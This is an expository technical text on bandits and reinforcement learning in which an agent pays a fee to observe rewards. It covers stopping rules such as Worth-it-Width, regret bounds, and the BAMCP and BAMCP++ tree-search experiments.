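The agent keeps an upper and a lower limit on each arm's average reward. It stops buying queries when one arm is clearly the best, or when no other arm could plausibly beat its choice by more than $w$. With two arms, 10,000 pulls, a fee of 1 per query and $\delta = 0.5$, $w$ is about 0.21.

Worth-it-Width also differs from ordinary algorithms in that it queries whichever of the two main contenders it has observed less. Most bandit algorithms soon avoid the arm that looks worse, since pulling it loses reward. Tucker and colleagues found that an algorithm of this kind, set to query until one arm was clearly best, did about as badly as one that always queried, because it never collected enough evidence on the worse arm to rule it out.

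No rule does best in every setting. Tucker and colleagues compared them on two arms, with a fee of 1 and horizons of 1,000 to 100,000. The mind-changing heuristic stopped querying earlier and was much more likely to commit to the wrong arm. That mattered little when the gap between the arms was small and the horizon short, but with larger gaps and longer horizons, it did worse than Worth-it-Width and the adaptive rule that weighs each query against the pulls remaining. In their supplementary tests, Fixed-N and Worth-it-Width did better than the heuristic at fees of 1 or less, and worse at higher fees.

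### Why the regret grows faster than in ordinary bandits

In an ordinary bandit, the best algorithms guarantee regret that grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. Tucker and colleagues proved that when each observation costs $c$, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $c^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. Fixed-N matches this rate, and Worth-it-Width matches it up to logarithmic factors.

The difference comes from how much the agent loses by comparing two nearly equal arms. If they differ by $\varepsilon$, telling them apart takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ observations. In an ordinary bandit, each observation of the worse arm loses only $\varepsilon$, so the comparison loses about $1/\varepsilon$ in total. Choosing without comparing risks losing $\varepsilon T$. The two losses are equal when $\varepsilon = 1/\sqrt{T}$, and both are then $\sqrt{T}$.

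Each observation costs the same fee $c$ however close the arms are. Telling apart two arms whose average rewards differ by $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ observations, so the comparison costs about $c/\varepsilon^2$. Always pulling the worse arm loses $\varepsilon T$ over $T$ pulls. The two losses are equal when $\varepsilon = (c/T)^{1/3}$, where each is $c^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. With a fee of 1 and 10,000 pulls, the hardest gap is about 0.046 and the regret is of order 460, compared with 100 in an ordinary bandit. With a million pulls, the regret is of order 10,000, compared with 1,000.

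To turn this into a proof, Tucker and colleagues consider a set of coins, one of which is slightly biased towards heads, by an amount based on $(c/T)^{1/3}$. An agent can't tell which coin is biased without paying for many observations. The constant in their bound is positive only if there are more than six coins. Schur and colleagues later proved a bound of the same order for two or more arms. Their bound also covers fees that differ between arms, with the sum of the fees replacing $c$.

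Krueger and colleagues took the $T^{2/3}$ rate from partial monitoring, the study of decisions in which the agent sees only some of the consequences of its actions. Tsuchiya and Ito (2024), in *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning*, sort these problems into four classes, with worst-case regret that is zero or grows as $\sqrt{T}$, $T^{2/3}$ or $T$. Bandits with paid observations are in the $T^{2/3}$ class. Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini (2025), in *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations*, credit Seldin and colleagues (2014) with matching upper and lower bounds of this order for agents that can pay to see the reward of any arm, including arms they did not pull.

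As the fee $c$ approaches zero, so does $c^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, but the agent still has to pull worse arms to learn about them. Tsuchiya and Ito's bound therefore adds a term of order $\sqrt{T}$. Ignoring the number of arms, the fee term is the larger of the two once $c$ exceeds about $1/\sqrt{T}$, or 0.01 for 10,000 pulls. Below that, the problem is about as hard as an ordinary bandit.

### When one arm is clearly better

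The $T^{2/3}$ rate describes the worst case, in which the gap between the arms is the size that causes the largest loss for that horizon. If the gap stays fixed as the horizon grows, the number of queries needs to grow only as $\log T$ to keep the expected loss from a wrong choice steady. A wrong choice loses at most an amount proportional to $T$, and each extra observation cuts the chance of making one by a roughly constant factor.

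Schur and colleagues worked out how the cost depends on the gap. They give each arm $x$ a difficulty

$$\Delta_c(x) = \frac{\Delta(x) + c(x)}{\Delta(x)^2} \quad\text{for a worse arm, and}\quad \frac{c(x)}{\Delta_{\min}^2} \quad\text{for the best arm,}$$

where $\Delta(x)$ is the arm's gap from the best one, $c(x)$ its fee, and $\Delta_{\min}$ the smallest gap. For independent arms with normally distributed noise of variance $\sigma^2$, they proved that the regret of any algorithm that does reasonably well on every bandit must grow at least as fast as $2\sigma^2 \log T$ times the sum of the difficulties.

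Suppose there are two arms with a gap of 0.5, fees of 1 and a noise variance of 1. The difficulty is 6 for the worse arm and 4 for the better one, so the leading term is $20 \log T$, or about 184 for 10,000 pulls and 276 for a million. Increasing the number of pulls a hundredfold raises this term by half, whereas $T^{2/3}$ grows more than twentyfold.

The better arm accounts for 40% of the cost in this example. In an ordinary bandit it would account for none, because the agent loses nothing by pulling the best arm. Here the agent pays a fee to observe a reward from either arm, so it has to pay even to confirm that the best arm is good.

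*Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Merlis, Efroni and Mannor, 2021) counts queries separately from regret instead of charging a fee. It shows that the number of queries needed to keep regret low depends on whether there is a tie for best arm, a difference that ordinary bandits don't have. If one arm is the best, about $\log T$ queries are enough. If two or more tie, then under standard assumptions an algorithm that does well on every bandit needs more. It can't be sure that the arms are equal, because a very small gap would produce almost the same results, so it has to keep checking.

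When observations carry a fee, the agent can therefore spend the most money when its choice matters least. If two arms are equal, it loses nothing by choosing either, but it may buy many observations before concluding that any remaining difference is too small to matter. The Worth-it-Width threshold limits this waste but can't eliminate it.

Merlis and colleagues also show that if the agent fixes a budget of $\log T$ queries from the start without knowing the gaps, its regret can grow exponentially as the gaps shrink. If it knows a lower limit on the gaps, a logarithmic budget is enough, even with ties.

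BuFALU, an algorithm by Merlis and colleagues, keeps querying the less certain of the two leading arms until it can tell which is better or until the possible gain falls below a threshold that shrinks over time. They ran it for 100,000 pulls on a bandit with two arms, where one arm always gave a reward of 1 and the other always gave 0. BuFALU made about 1/150 as many queries as the other algorithms, and its regret before fees was about four times as high. With fees included, it did better than the others when a query cost more than 0.0025, or 0.25% of the best reward. When they added a second arm that always gave 1, BuFALU used its whole query allowance and did no better than the others. These rewards had no noise, but Merlis and colleagues report similar results on noisy bandits with five arms.

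### When arms resemble each other and fees differ

Under the rules so far, an agent learns about each arm separately. It can save a lot of money if one arm's reward also gives information about others. If two adverts are nearly identical, for example, testing the cheaper one may be enough.

Schur and colleagues designed two algorithms that use such similarities through a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which nearby arms tend to have similar rewards. One of them, GP-C-LUCB, compares the arm with the highest guaranteed reward to whichever other arm has the highest plausible reward, and queries the one whose reward is less certain. It stops querying when the second arm's possible advantage over the first falls below a threshold that, like $w$, depends on the cube root of $1/T$.

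C3-GP also accounts for the cost of each query. It first queries the arms with the most uncertain rewards, for at most $T^{4/7}$ pulls (77 when T is 2,000). It then scores each challenger by its possible advantage, adjusted for its uncertainty, its fee and how bad it might turn out to be, and stops querying when no score is high enough. A cheap query can reduce uncertainty about an expensive neighbouring arm, so C3-GP may never have to query the expensive one.

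In 2026, Schur and colleagues compared both algorithms with Fixed-N and Worth-it-Width. Their standard test had 50 arms and 2,000 pulls, and they averaged the results over 30 runs. They placed the arms at random points in a square and drew the rewards so that nearby arms had similar ones. The fee was either 1 for every arm or a random amount for each arm, averaging 0.5.

As the number of arms grew, the regret of Worth-it-Width rose quickly, while that of the two new algorithms rose only slightly. Both new algorithms also had lower regret at every horizon tested. Fixed-N did poorly even with equal fees, which the paper attributes to its fixed number of queries. C3-GP had its clearest advantage when some arms had higher fees. Its regret stayed nearly the same, while that of the other three rose. On power plant data with 16 arms and random fees between 1 and 5, both new algorithms again did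 better than the older rules, and C3-GP did best.

The comparison put the older rules at a disadvantage because Tucker and colleagues had designed them for independent arms with equal fees. Schur and colleagues had to run them as if every arm had the highest fee, which makes them stop too early or misjudge cheap arms when fees vary. They also gave Fixed-N a base algorithm that could use the similarities between arms, but Worth-it-Width had to learn about each of the 50 arms separately. The tests with equal fees remove only the first disadvantage. They did not include the mind-changing heuristic, which had been the strongest competitor at higher fees, or Tucker and colleagues' adaptive rule, which had been the strongest at longer horizons.

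The results are good evidence that an agent should use what it knows about similar arms and different fees. They are weaker evidence about which rule stops at the best time when the arms are unrelated. In that setting, the new algorithms have better theoretical guarantees when there are many arms. The bound for C3-GP grows with the cube root of the number of arms, while the bound that Tucker and colleagues proved for Worth-it-Width grows in direct proportion to the number of arms. For 50 arms, those factors are about 3.7 and 50.

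## Can tree search find the schedule?

Dynamic programming finds the best schedule exactly, but only for small problems. Schulze and Evans wanted a planner that could also handle larger ones, so they used Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which simulates many possible futures and grows a tree of the promising ones. They did not program the planner to query first and then stop, so that schedule had to come from its simulations.

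### Why the usual exploration rules never ask

An optimistic agent adds a bonus to the estimated reward of any option it is unsure about, then picks the one with the highest score. In an ordinary bandit, this makes it try every arm, and disappointing results lower the scores. When the agent must pay to observe rewards, it also has to choose whether to query. In the 2018 bandit, both arms start with an expected reward of 0.5 and a query costs 0.5. If the bonus is 0.3, pulling an arm scores 0.8 without a query and 0.3 with one. The agent skips the query and sees no reward, so the scores are the same at the next pull. A larger bonus raises both scores equally, so the agent still never queries.

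Thompson sampling draws one possible set of reward rates from the posterior and acts as if those were the true rates. An agent that knew the true rates would never pay to see a reward, so an agent using Thompson sampling never queries. Its posterior stays equal to its prior, and in the 2018 bandit it switches between the arms at random until the horizon. Krueger and colleagues note that paying to see a reward is always worse by at least $c$ than not paying, and that neither optimism nor Thompson sampling can therefore be used to decide when to query.

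Temporal-difference learning estimates the value of each action from experience, as the reward it brings plus the value of the state it leads to. If the agent treats "pull arm A" and "pull arm A and query" as separate actions, both earn the same reward and lead to the same state, so their true values satisfy

$$Q(\text{pull and query}) = Q(\text{pull}) - c.$$

As the agent's estimates improve, it more strongly avoids querying. Random exploration produces a few queries, but Schulze and Evans point out that it fails when some actions need many queries.

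The button example in *Beyond Optimism* shows the same failure. The agent is in a corridor with a small coin nearby and a large coin far away. An optimistic agent assumes that both coins are equally valuable and walks to the nearer one without paying for monitoring. It doesn't observe the reward, so it never revises that assumption and collects the small coin forever. Frequent, informative rewards elsewhere in the corridor don't help, because the agent still can't see what the coins are worth.

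Researchers have found ways to make such agents ask for rewards. The method in *Beyond Optimism* heads for the least-tried combination of state and action whenever $\log t$ divided by the number of times the agent has tried it exceeds a threshold. Asking counts as an action, so the rule makes the agent ask. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* alternates between two learners, one of which is meant to make the agent observe every reward it can. Both methods get the agent to ask, but neither determines how many queries are worth their cost. The threshold rule, for example, depends only on counts and elapsed time, so it keeps trying every combination, at a falling rate, whether a query costs 0.01 or 100 and whether ten pulls remain or ten thousand.

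### Putting beliefs into the state

A query changes only the agent's beliefs, not the reward or the next state, so a planner can account for its benefit only if beliefs are part of the problem. Schulze and Evans therefore turn active reinforcement learning into a Bayes-adaptive MDP, in which each state combines the ordinary state with the agent's current beliefs.

In the 2018 bandit, this combined state consists of the two Beta counts for each arm and the number of pulls left. There are four actions, because the agent can pull either arm with or without a query. The blank it sees without a query becomes a null reward, $\bot$, which the belief update ignores. Every pull reduces the number left by 1, but only a pull with a query adds 1 to one of the counts. The two versions of a pull now lead to different states, so their values no longer have to differ by exactly $c$.

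The agent may not know the arms' success rates, but it does know how likely each result is under its own beliefs and how each result would change them. The enlarged problem is therefore an ordinary planning problem with nothing hidden, and its best policy is the Bayes-optimal one. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) observes that exploration then appears in the Bellman equation without anyone adding a bonus by hand. A Bellman equation defines the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it, and the formula for working backwards in the previous section is one example.

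With 15 pulls, the best plan under the agent's prior is to query only the first pull, which has an expected total of 8.75. Never querying has an expected total of 7.5. But an agent that skips the first query can still query the second pull, so the value of skipping is 8.625. Delaying the query by one pull therefore lowers the expected total by only 0.125.

This small difference is a problem for a planner that estimates values by simulation. If an estimation error makes it skip the query, it loses only 0.125. But it faces almost the same decision at the next pull and can repeat the mistake until the horizon, by which point it has lost the whole 1.25 that a query would have gained.

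### How BAMCP searches

Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, introduced the search algorithm that Schulze and Evans adapted, Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning (BAMCP). Before each real action, it runs thousands of simulated futures from the agent's current beliefs. In the bandit, each simulation works as follows:

1. **Sample a model.** BAMCP draws a success rate for each arm from the posterior and uses those rates for the whole simulation.
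2. **Select actions.** At each point that the tree already contains, BAMCP picks the action with the highest upper confidence bound (UCB). This is $Q(n,a) + u\sqrt{\log N(n)/N(n,a)}$, where $Q(n,a)$ is the average total that followed action $a$ at point $n$, $N(n)$ and $N(n,a)$ count earlier visits, and $u$ controls how readily the search tries neglected actions.
3. **Expand the tree.** When the simulation reaches a point that isn't in the tree, BAMCP adds it. Each simulation adds at most one.
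4. **Roll out.** A quick, simple policy plays the remaining pulls, and BAMCP adds nothing to the tree while it does so.
5. **Back up.** BAMCP works out the total that followed each action along the path and adds it to that action's average.

When the simulations finish, the agent takes whichever first action has the highest average. If it queried, it updates its beliefs. Then it starts a new search for the next pull.

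BAMCP doesn't need to apply Bayes' rule inside the tree to update the simulated agent's beliefs after a query, because the tree groups the sampled models by the results they produce. Take the earlier arm that gives a 1 either 80% or 20% of the time, each equally likely. Out of 100 simulations that query it, about 50 use the 80% rate, and about 40 of those see a 1. The other 50 or so use the 20% rate, and about 10 of those see a 1. So about 80% of the simulations that continue from a 1 use the higher rate, and Bayes' rule also gives 80%. Guez and colleagues prove that this holds at every point in the tree. The method saves a lot of computation when beliefs are complicated, and *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) still builds on it.

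Schulze and Evans adapted the tree search of Guez and colleagues to paid observations. Their agent has beliefs about rewards, whereas Guez and colleagues had assumed known rewards and unknown transitions. A simulated query subtracts $c$ and splits the tree according to the result. A pull without a query adds its reward to the total but doesn't split the tree. Rollouts never query, because the rollout policy doesn't learn and a query would subtract $c$ with no benefit.

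With enough simulations, BAMCP converges to the Bayes-optimal policy, even with paid observations. Guez and colleagues report that convergence is slow when two options are close in value, as in an ordinary bandit where they were worth 10.088 and 10.0836. They also warn that the search has no guarantees for a finite number of simulations, and that it can go wrong for a long time if the best policy is in a part of the tree where rewards are generally low. Paid observations come close to this case, because every branch that begins with a query starts out $c$ behind.

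The tree also grows quickly. Each pull in the 2018 bandit can go six ways: either arm without a query, or either arm with a query and a result of 1 or 0. A tree of every history has about 56,000 points after six pulls and 336,000 after seven, so 200,000 simulations can't cover every seven-pull history. The search can go much deeper on some branches by exploring others less, but when the horizon is 40, rollouts supply most of the pulls in most early simulations.

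### Why the search asks too little

BAMCP's rollouts use a Q-learner, a simple temporal-difference method, trained on the rewards the agent has seen in the real environment. Schulze and Evans describe a vicious circle. The Q-learner can improve only if the agent queries, and the agent queries only if simulated queries lead to higher totals. For that to happen, the simulated agent must act on what it sees, and the rollouts don't. If a simulated arm gives a large reward ten times out of ten, the rollout is still just as likely to choose the other arm.

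If a simulated agent with 15 pulls queries the first and then picks arms at random, its expected return is 0 from the first pull after the fee and 0.5 from each of the other 14, for a total of 7. Without the query, the total would be 7.5. The difference is exactly the fee, so a planner that relies on random rollouts reaches the same conclusion as temporal-difference learning.

The estimate improves if the simulated agent sometimes uses the result. Suppose that after one query it picks the better-looking arm with probability $p$ on each later pull. It then expects $0.375 + 0.25p$ per pull, and the query beats never asking only if

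$$(T-1)(0.375 + 0.25p) > 0.5\,T.$$

$p$ has to be above 55% with 40 pulls, 64% with 15, 68% with 12, and 90% with 6. The shorter the horizon, the better the simulated agent has to play for the search to show that a query is worthwhile.

At $T = 12$, a simulated agent that queries now must pick the better-looking arm about 95% of the time afterwards to beat querying one pull later and then playing perfectly, but 68% is enough to beat never querying. Schulze and Evans say that at short horizons a query is optimal only if the agent plays flawlessly afterwards, so that most simulations that begin with a query turn out badly. That is close to right when the alternative is to query one pull later, but too strong when it is never to query. BAMCP's averages include the simulations in which it was still trying out bad moves, so they reach the 95% standard only after the search has concentrated on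 good play in every important branch.

Random variation between simulations adds to the difficulty. Under this prior, some simulations draw much better arms than others, so the total reward from 15 pulls has a standard deviation of nearly 5. Even with perfect play after the first pull, reliably detecting a difference of 0.125 would take roughly 10,000 simulations of each option. The search had far more than that, so chance alone can't explain the failures in the experiments. Poor play after the query probably matters more.

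### Two repairs

Schulze and Evans's modified algorithm, BAMCP++, changes how the tree grows and how the rollouts behave.

The first change is delayed tree expansion. In BAMCP, one unlucky rollout can make a query look very bad, and UCB may then rarely try it for a long time. BAMCP++ runs several rollouts from a new point in the tree before using UCB to choose among the actions there. Averaging them makes the early estimates less noisy, so the search is less likely to abandon a query too soon.

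Delayed expansion can't correct a rollout policy that wastes information, because the average of many random rollouts is still the value of random play. The second change, which Schulze and Evans call episodic rollouts, addresses this by giving each simulation its own copy of the Q-learner. The copy starts with what the agent has learned from real queries and also learns from the simulated ones. If a simulated query of arm A gives a 1, the copy raises its estimate for arm A, and the rest of the rollout picks arm A more often. The search discards the copy when the simulation ends.

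The rollouts still don't play perfectly, because they sample actions from a Boltzmann distribution. They favour the arm with the higher estimate but sometimes pick the other. That preference is enough to make a query look worthwhile at long horizons, where $p$ only needs to be a little above one half, but it is much less likely to be enough at 12 pulls.

Episodic rollouts are slower, but Schulze and Evans accept this to get better estimates. They compare the design with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for playing board games, which also uses a fast learned model to guide its search. Even with these changes, the search is still guaranteed to converge, because the tree would eventually cover every possible future and make rollouts unnecessary.

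### What the bandit experiments measured

In the 2018 bandit, the arms' true success rates, which the agents didn't know, were 0.2 and 0.8. The horizon ranged up to 40 pulls, and both algorithms ran 200,000 simulations. The researchers chose $u$ and BAMCP++'s delayed-expansion setting by trying a range of values. They averaged the returns over 100 runs.

At horizons longer than about 15, BAMCP++'s returns were mostly close to those of an agent that always pulls the better arm, minus the cost of three queries. BAMCP's returns were closer to those of an agent that picks arms at random. The two algorithms had the same prior and the same number of simulations, so the difference came from the repairs.

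The researchers also recorded how often BAMCP queried at each pull. It almost never queried with a horizon of 30, and did so with low probability with a horizon of 50. It could use the results of the queries it made, but it made too few to learn much.

At 12 pulls, BAMCP++ also did badly, even though the Bayes-optimal agent would query. To see why, the researchers looked at its value estimates for the first pull when the horizon was 15. After 100,000 simulations, the estimate for not querying was still higher than the estimate for querying.

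The table separates what follows from the mathematics and what Schulze and Evans observed.

| Horizon | What the Bayes-optimal agent does (derived) | What the search did (measured) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Queries the first pull, then stops | BAMCP++ did badly |
| 15 | Queries the first pull, then stops | Not querying still looked better after 100,000 simulations |
| 30 | Queries the first few pulls | BAMCP almost never queried |
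| 50 | Queries the first few pulls | BAMCP queried with low probability |

The best query schedule depends on the agent's prior, the fee and the horizon, not on whether a planner finds it. BAMCP's failure to query is therefore no evidence against asking early, and BAMCP++'s good returns don't prove that early queries are optimal. Those returns show that a general planner can do well on this bandit without having the schedule built in.

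The benchmark is the expected return of an agent that always pulls the better arm and pays for three queries, which is $0.8T - 1.5$, or 8.1 for 12 pulls. Even the Bayes-optimal policy can't expect that much, because it starts out ignorant and has to guess on the first pull. It makes a single query, which leads it to the better arm 80% of the time, and earns 7.48 on average for 12 pulls, while random pulls earn 6. For 15 pulls, the benchmark is 10.5, the Bayes-optimal policy earns 9.52 and random pulls earn 7.5. A planner could therefore play optimally at short horizons and still be visibly below the benchmark line.

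The test was also too easy, because the two arms differed by 0.6, while under the agent's prior they differ by about 0.4 on average. A planner that stops querying too soon loses less on such a bandit than on one where the results are harder to interpret. A better test would draw many bandits from the prior and compare the planner's average return with the exact value from dynamic programming.

The number of runs also limits what we can learn from the returns. For the Bayes-optimal plan at 15 pulls, the average of 100 runs has a standard error of nearly 0.4, which is almost the cost of a query. The error is this large mostly because the agent sometimes commits to the wrong arm. The returns are precise enough to distinguish BAMCP++ from random play at longer horizons, but not to tell whether it made two queries or three, or made them one pull late. The record of how often an algorithm queries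 at each pull is better evidence of its query schedule.

For this bandit, the search also takes more computation than solving the problem exactly. If it runs 200,000 simulations before each of 40 pulls, it simulates 8 million futures in a single run, while dynamic programming needs to evaluate each of the 135,751 states only once. This is partly because BAMCP stores each sequence of events separately, even when several lead to the same beliefs. Guez and colleagues tried merging such sequences and saw only a marginal improvement, but in problems where every step was informative. With paid observations, most pulls leave the agent's beliefs unchanged, so there are many more duplicates to merge.

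### The same failure without a fee

To find out whether BAMCP's trouble was specific to paid observations, Schulze and Evans tested it on the Double-Loop, a standard problem in which the agent sees every reward for free. Two loops of $L$ states each meet at a common starting point, and the best policy is to go all the way round the left loop repeatedly. The agent knows the rewards but has to learn where its actions lead.

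Guez and colleagues used the version with $L = 4$, where BAMCP earned 387.6 in 1,000 steps, the highest score of the eight methods they compared. Schulze and Evans kept $u = 3$ and 10,000 simulations but lengthened the loops to as many as 10 states. BAMCP's performance dropped rapidly once $L$ exceeded 4, and at the longest loops it did no better than a simple Q-learner.

The reason is much the same as in the bandit. Suppose the agent has tried both loops and estimates that the far end of the left one is probably worse than the right loop. Checking the far end again may still be worthwhile, because if the left loop is better, the agent can go round it many times. The search will discover this only if its simulations also go round many times. A rollout that picks between the two actions at random reaches the far end of the left loop about once in 16 attempts when $L = 4$, and about once in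 1,000 when $L = 10$.

BAMCP does badly whenever information increases reward only through a long run of good decisions, with or without a fee. Paid observations always have that structure, because the agent pays the whole fee immediately and recovers it a little at a time. BAMCP's strong results on standard problems, including the short Double-Loop, were therefore weak evidence of how well it would handle queries.

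### A simpler rule does better

In 2023, Tucker and colleagues repeated the bandit experiment, again with 100 runs, and compared BAMCP++ with rules designed for bandits. BAMCP++ did no better than chance until the horizon reached about 15. Both BAMCP++ and the mind-changing cost heuristic came close to the line for the better arm minus three queries, but the heuristic did so at shorter horizons. It also earned more overall and needed far less computation. Tucker and colleagues left BAMCP++ out of the comparisons in their main paper because it needed so much computation, so there is no evidence on how it would do with thousands of pulls.

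When the error setting was raised far enough, Fixed-N and the adaptive rule matched or beat the heuristic and BAMCP++. But someone using those rules on a new problem wouldn't know which setting to choose, so this result isn't a reason to prefer them at short horizons.

The heuristic has an advantage in this comparison because the form of the optimal schedule is built into it. It decides only whether to stop querying, and once it stops, it commits to an arm for good. BAMCP++ had to find that form by searching through schedules that can query at any pull. That flexibility is a disadvantage in a bandit with unchanging rewards, but it is useful in problems where the agent should query at some states and not at others.

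*Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (2026) presents a tree search for problems in which the agent can't fully see the state. The search concentrates on observations that are likely to matter and penalizes splitting the tree over the others, so it can search deeper with the same computation. Such a penalty could make BAMCP worse when observations are paid, because BAMCP already neglects queries. To avoid this, the planner would need a good estimate of what the queries were worth.

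In a bandit, the theory gives a planner such an estimate, because the value of stopping with $n$ pulls left is exactly $nM$. A search could use that value in place of a rollout, so random play would no longer hide the benefit of querying. At 15 pulls, the search would then value a single query at 8.75 and never querying at 7.5 after looking one pull ahead.

A search that used this shortcut would still have to look at least two queries ahead when queries are worthwhile only in combination, as in the earlier example with a known arm that gives 0.7. This is much easier than simulating every pull to the horizon, but it depends on the agent being right to repeat a single arm after it stops querying. That is true of a bandit with unchanging rewards, but not of every problem that tree search can handle.

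## Does the agent still ask early when it moves between states?

In an MDP, the agent still asks early in the sense that it asks soon after it first faces a decision that the answer could change. It doesn't ask all its questions in one block at the start, because it can query a reward only in its current state and may do better to explore first.

### Where the bandit proof fails

The rearrangement by Schur and colleagues simulates a bandit policy's unqueried pulls and leaves them out of the real bandit. This works because an unqueried pull changes nothing. In an MDP, an unqueried step moves the agent, so a policy that queries at the far end of a corridor has to walk there first. The step also shows the agent where the action leads, because the agent always sees its state, even without a query. A simulation can't supply that information unless whoever runs it already knows where the action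 leads.

The proof does carry over in one special case, where the environment returns to its starting state after a fixed number of steps (each run is an episode) and the agent already knows where every action leads, with no chance involved. Each route then works like an arm and each episode like a pull. The agent learns nothing from an episode without a query, so it can run all the episodes that contain queries first and then repeat one route. If chance affects where the agent goes, the simulated agent may query a state that the real one doesn't reach.

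Krueger and colleagues note that, for the same reason, an agent in an MDP can benefit from taking an action that looks worse even if it doesn't query the reward. This is never true in a bandit.

### Learning the map before asking

Krueger and colleagues add that the optimal agent sometimes learns the transitions before it queries any rewards, so that it can choose its queries better.

Suppose in each episode an agent goes through one of two doors and takes the only action in the room behind it, which gives a reward of 1 or 0. As in the 2018 bandit, the agent has a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior for each room, and each query subtracts 0.5 from its return. The agent starts with a probability of 0.5 that the doors lead to different rooms and 0.5 that they lead to the same room. If they lead to the same room, every query is wasted, because both doors have the same expected reward.

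An agent that queries in the first episode and then stops gains 0.125 in each of the remaining $E-1$ episodes if there are two rooms, and nothing if there is one. After the fee, it expects to gain

$$0.0625\,(E-1) - 0.5.$$

It could instead go through one door without asking, go through the other in the next episode, and query only if it finds itself in a new room. It then expects to gain

$$0.0625\,(E-2) - 0.25.$$

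Waiting one episode loses 0.0625 in reward and saves 0.25 in fees. The agent that asks immediately needs 10 episodes to gain more reward than it pays in fees, while the agent that looks first needs seven. Looking first is also better at longer horizons, even if the agent plans many queries. Perfect knowledge of two different rooms adds only about 0.203 per episode, so waiting one episode loses at most about 0.1 on average.

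The algorithm in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023) follows this order. It explores the environment without any rewards, then asks a human teacher about the rewards of a few state-action pairs. The number of questions depends on how complicated the reward function might be, whereas with standard methods it also grows with the complexity of the transitions. The algorithm is designed to ask few questions, but an ARL agent must also account for the reward it gives up while it explores.

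### Rewards that can't change a choice

Some rewards are never worth a query, however uncertain the agent is about them. Krueger and colleagues call a state-action pair unavoidable if the agent encounters it no matter which actions it takes. Their example is the starting board in chess, which occurs exactly once in every game.

To see why, let $d_\pi(s,a)$ be the average number of times per episode that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $r(s,a)$ be the average reward. Two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ differ in expected return by

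$$\sum_{s,a}\big(d_\pi(s,a) - d_{\pi'}(s,a)\big)\,r(s,a).$$

If every policy takes an action equally often, that action's term is always zero and its reward can't affect which policy is best. But if some policies take it once and others take it twice, its reward matters, even though every policy takes it.

Researchers have built small environments to test whether agents can identify which rewards matter. In Late Fork, from Schulze and Evans, the agent goes down a corridor where each state has only one action, then chooses between two actions. In Early Fork, it chooses at the start, and each option leads down its own corridor. Krueger and colleagues' long-Y has length 10 and splits only at the end, so the agent should query only the last two states.

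In a Late Fork with two corridor actions, the agent earns $r_1$ and $r_2$ in the corridor, then chooses between $r_a$ and $r_b$ at the fork. The two possible totals, $r_1 + r_2 + r_a$ and $r_1 + r_2 + r_b$, differ by $r_a - r_b$, so the corridor rewards don't affect which choice is better. With the prior and fee from the 2018 bandit, the fork is that bandit, with episodes in place of pulls. A single query the first time the agent reaches the fork gains $0.125(E-5)$ over $E$ episodes, or 1.875 over 20. Also querying both corridor actions in the first episode would add 1 in fees and reduce the gain to 0.875.

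Suppose instead that the choice comes first and each branch has two actions, for totals of $r_{a1} + r_{a2}$ and $r_{b1} + r_{b2}$. All four rewards affect the choice, and Schulze and Evans conclude that the agent should query everywhere, which is too strong if the horizon is short. Each branch starts with an expected total of 1. One query on the first branch moves its estimate to 1.25 or 0.75, so choosing the branch with the higher estimate then yields 1.125 on average. If the agent queries both actions on that branch in the same episode, the average is still 1.125, for twice the fee. The second query is worth its fee only as part of a longer plan.

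The cancelling argument also requires that the corridor's rewards give no information about the rewards at the fork. If the agent's prior links them, for example because the same kind of task comes up in both places, a query in the corridor can be useful, and the agent can make it without a detour.

### Does tree search ask in the right places?

Schulze and Evans ran BAMCP++, their modified tree search, on the Late Fork with two corridor actions and a fee of 0.5. In one condition the agent knew where every action led, and in the other it knew only which actions were available in each state. The agent's average return over 50 runs came close to the best possible once it had more than 17 episodes.

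With a horizon of 20 episodes, the agent never queried at the corridor actions but sometimes did at the fork, so a graph of its query probability over time shows a row of spikes. The search found the right places to ask by simulation alone. However, even in the harder condition, the agent already knew that the corridor states offered only one action, so it didn't have to discover that they were unavoidable.

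The record is less convincing about when the agent asks. Under this prior, the best plan for 20 episodes is to query once, at the first fork, but spikes at later forks mean the agent sometimes asked late or more than once.

Schulze and Evans then tried larger problems, again with a fee of 0.5. They generated 25 random MDPs, each with five states and three actions per state, and compared BAMCP++ with two simpler agents. First-N queries each action the first $N$ times the agent takes it. The other is a version of the mind-changing cost heuristic, which queries whenever

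$$c\,\mu < E\,(Q_{\max} - \bar{V}).$$

Here $E$ is the number of episodes left, $Q_{\max}$ is the most an episode could be worth, $\bar{V}$ is the value of the best policy the agent knows, and $\mu$ is a setting that stands for the number of queries needed to change the agent's policy. This comparison does not depend on the current action, so the agent queries the reward for every action it takes, including unavoidable ones, until it stops querying.

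On the random MDPs, BAMCP++ earned an average return of 60.2, against 55.7 for First-N and 48.5 for the heuristic. It made no more queries than First-N, which suggests that it chose them better. The conditions were ideal for BAMCP++, since its prior was the exact distribution that generated the problems. The returns varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 8.8 for BAMCP++ and 16 for First-N.

The results on the forks were mixed. An agent could earn at most 1 per episode, so the average shortfall from 30 or 50 shows how much each agent lost to fees and mistakes:

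| Task (corridor length) | BAMCP++, 30 episodes | First-N, 30 episodes | BAMCP++, 50 episodes | First-N, 50 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late Fork (4) | 1.8 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| Late Fork (5) | 2.6 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| Early Fork (4) | 4.1 | 5.5 | 8.8 | 6.8 |
| Early Fork (5) | 6.2 | 6.3 | 17.1 | 7.1 |

BAMCP++ lost less on all four tasks with 30 episodes, but First-N lost less on all four with 50. On the longest Early Fork, even the heuristic had a higher return than BAMCP++ (39.3 against 32.9).

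First-N's losses hardly grew with the horizon, because it pays nearly all its fees at the start. On the Late Fork with four corridor actions, it averaged 46.3 out of 50. It apparently queried each action only once, since querying each corridor action twice would have cost 4 and left at most 46. Its indiscriminate queries therefore wasted only about 2 on the corridor.

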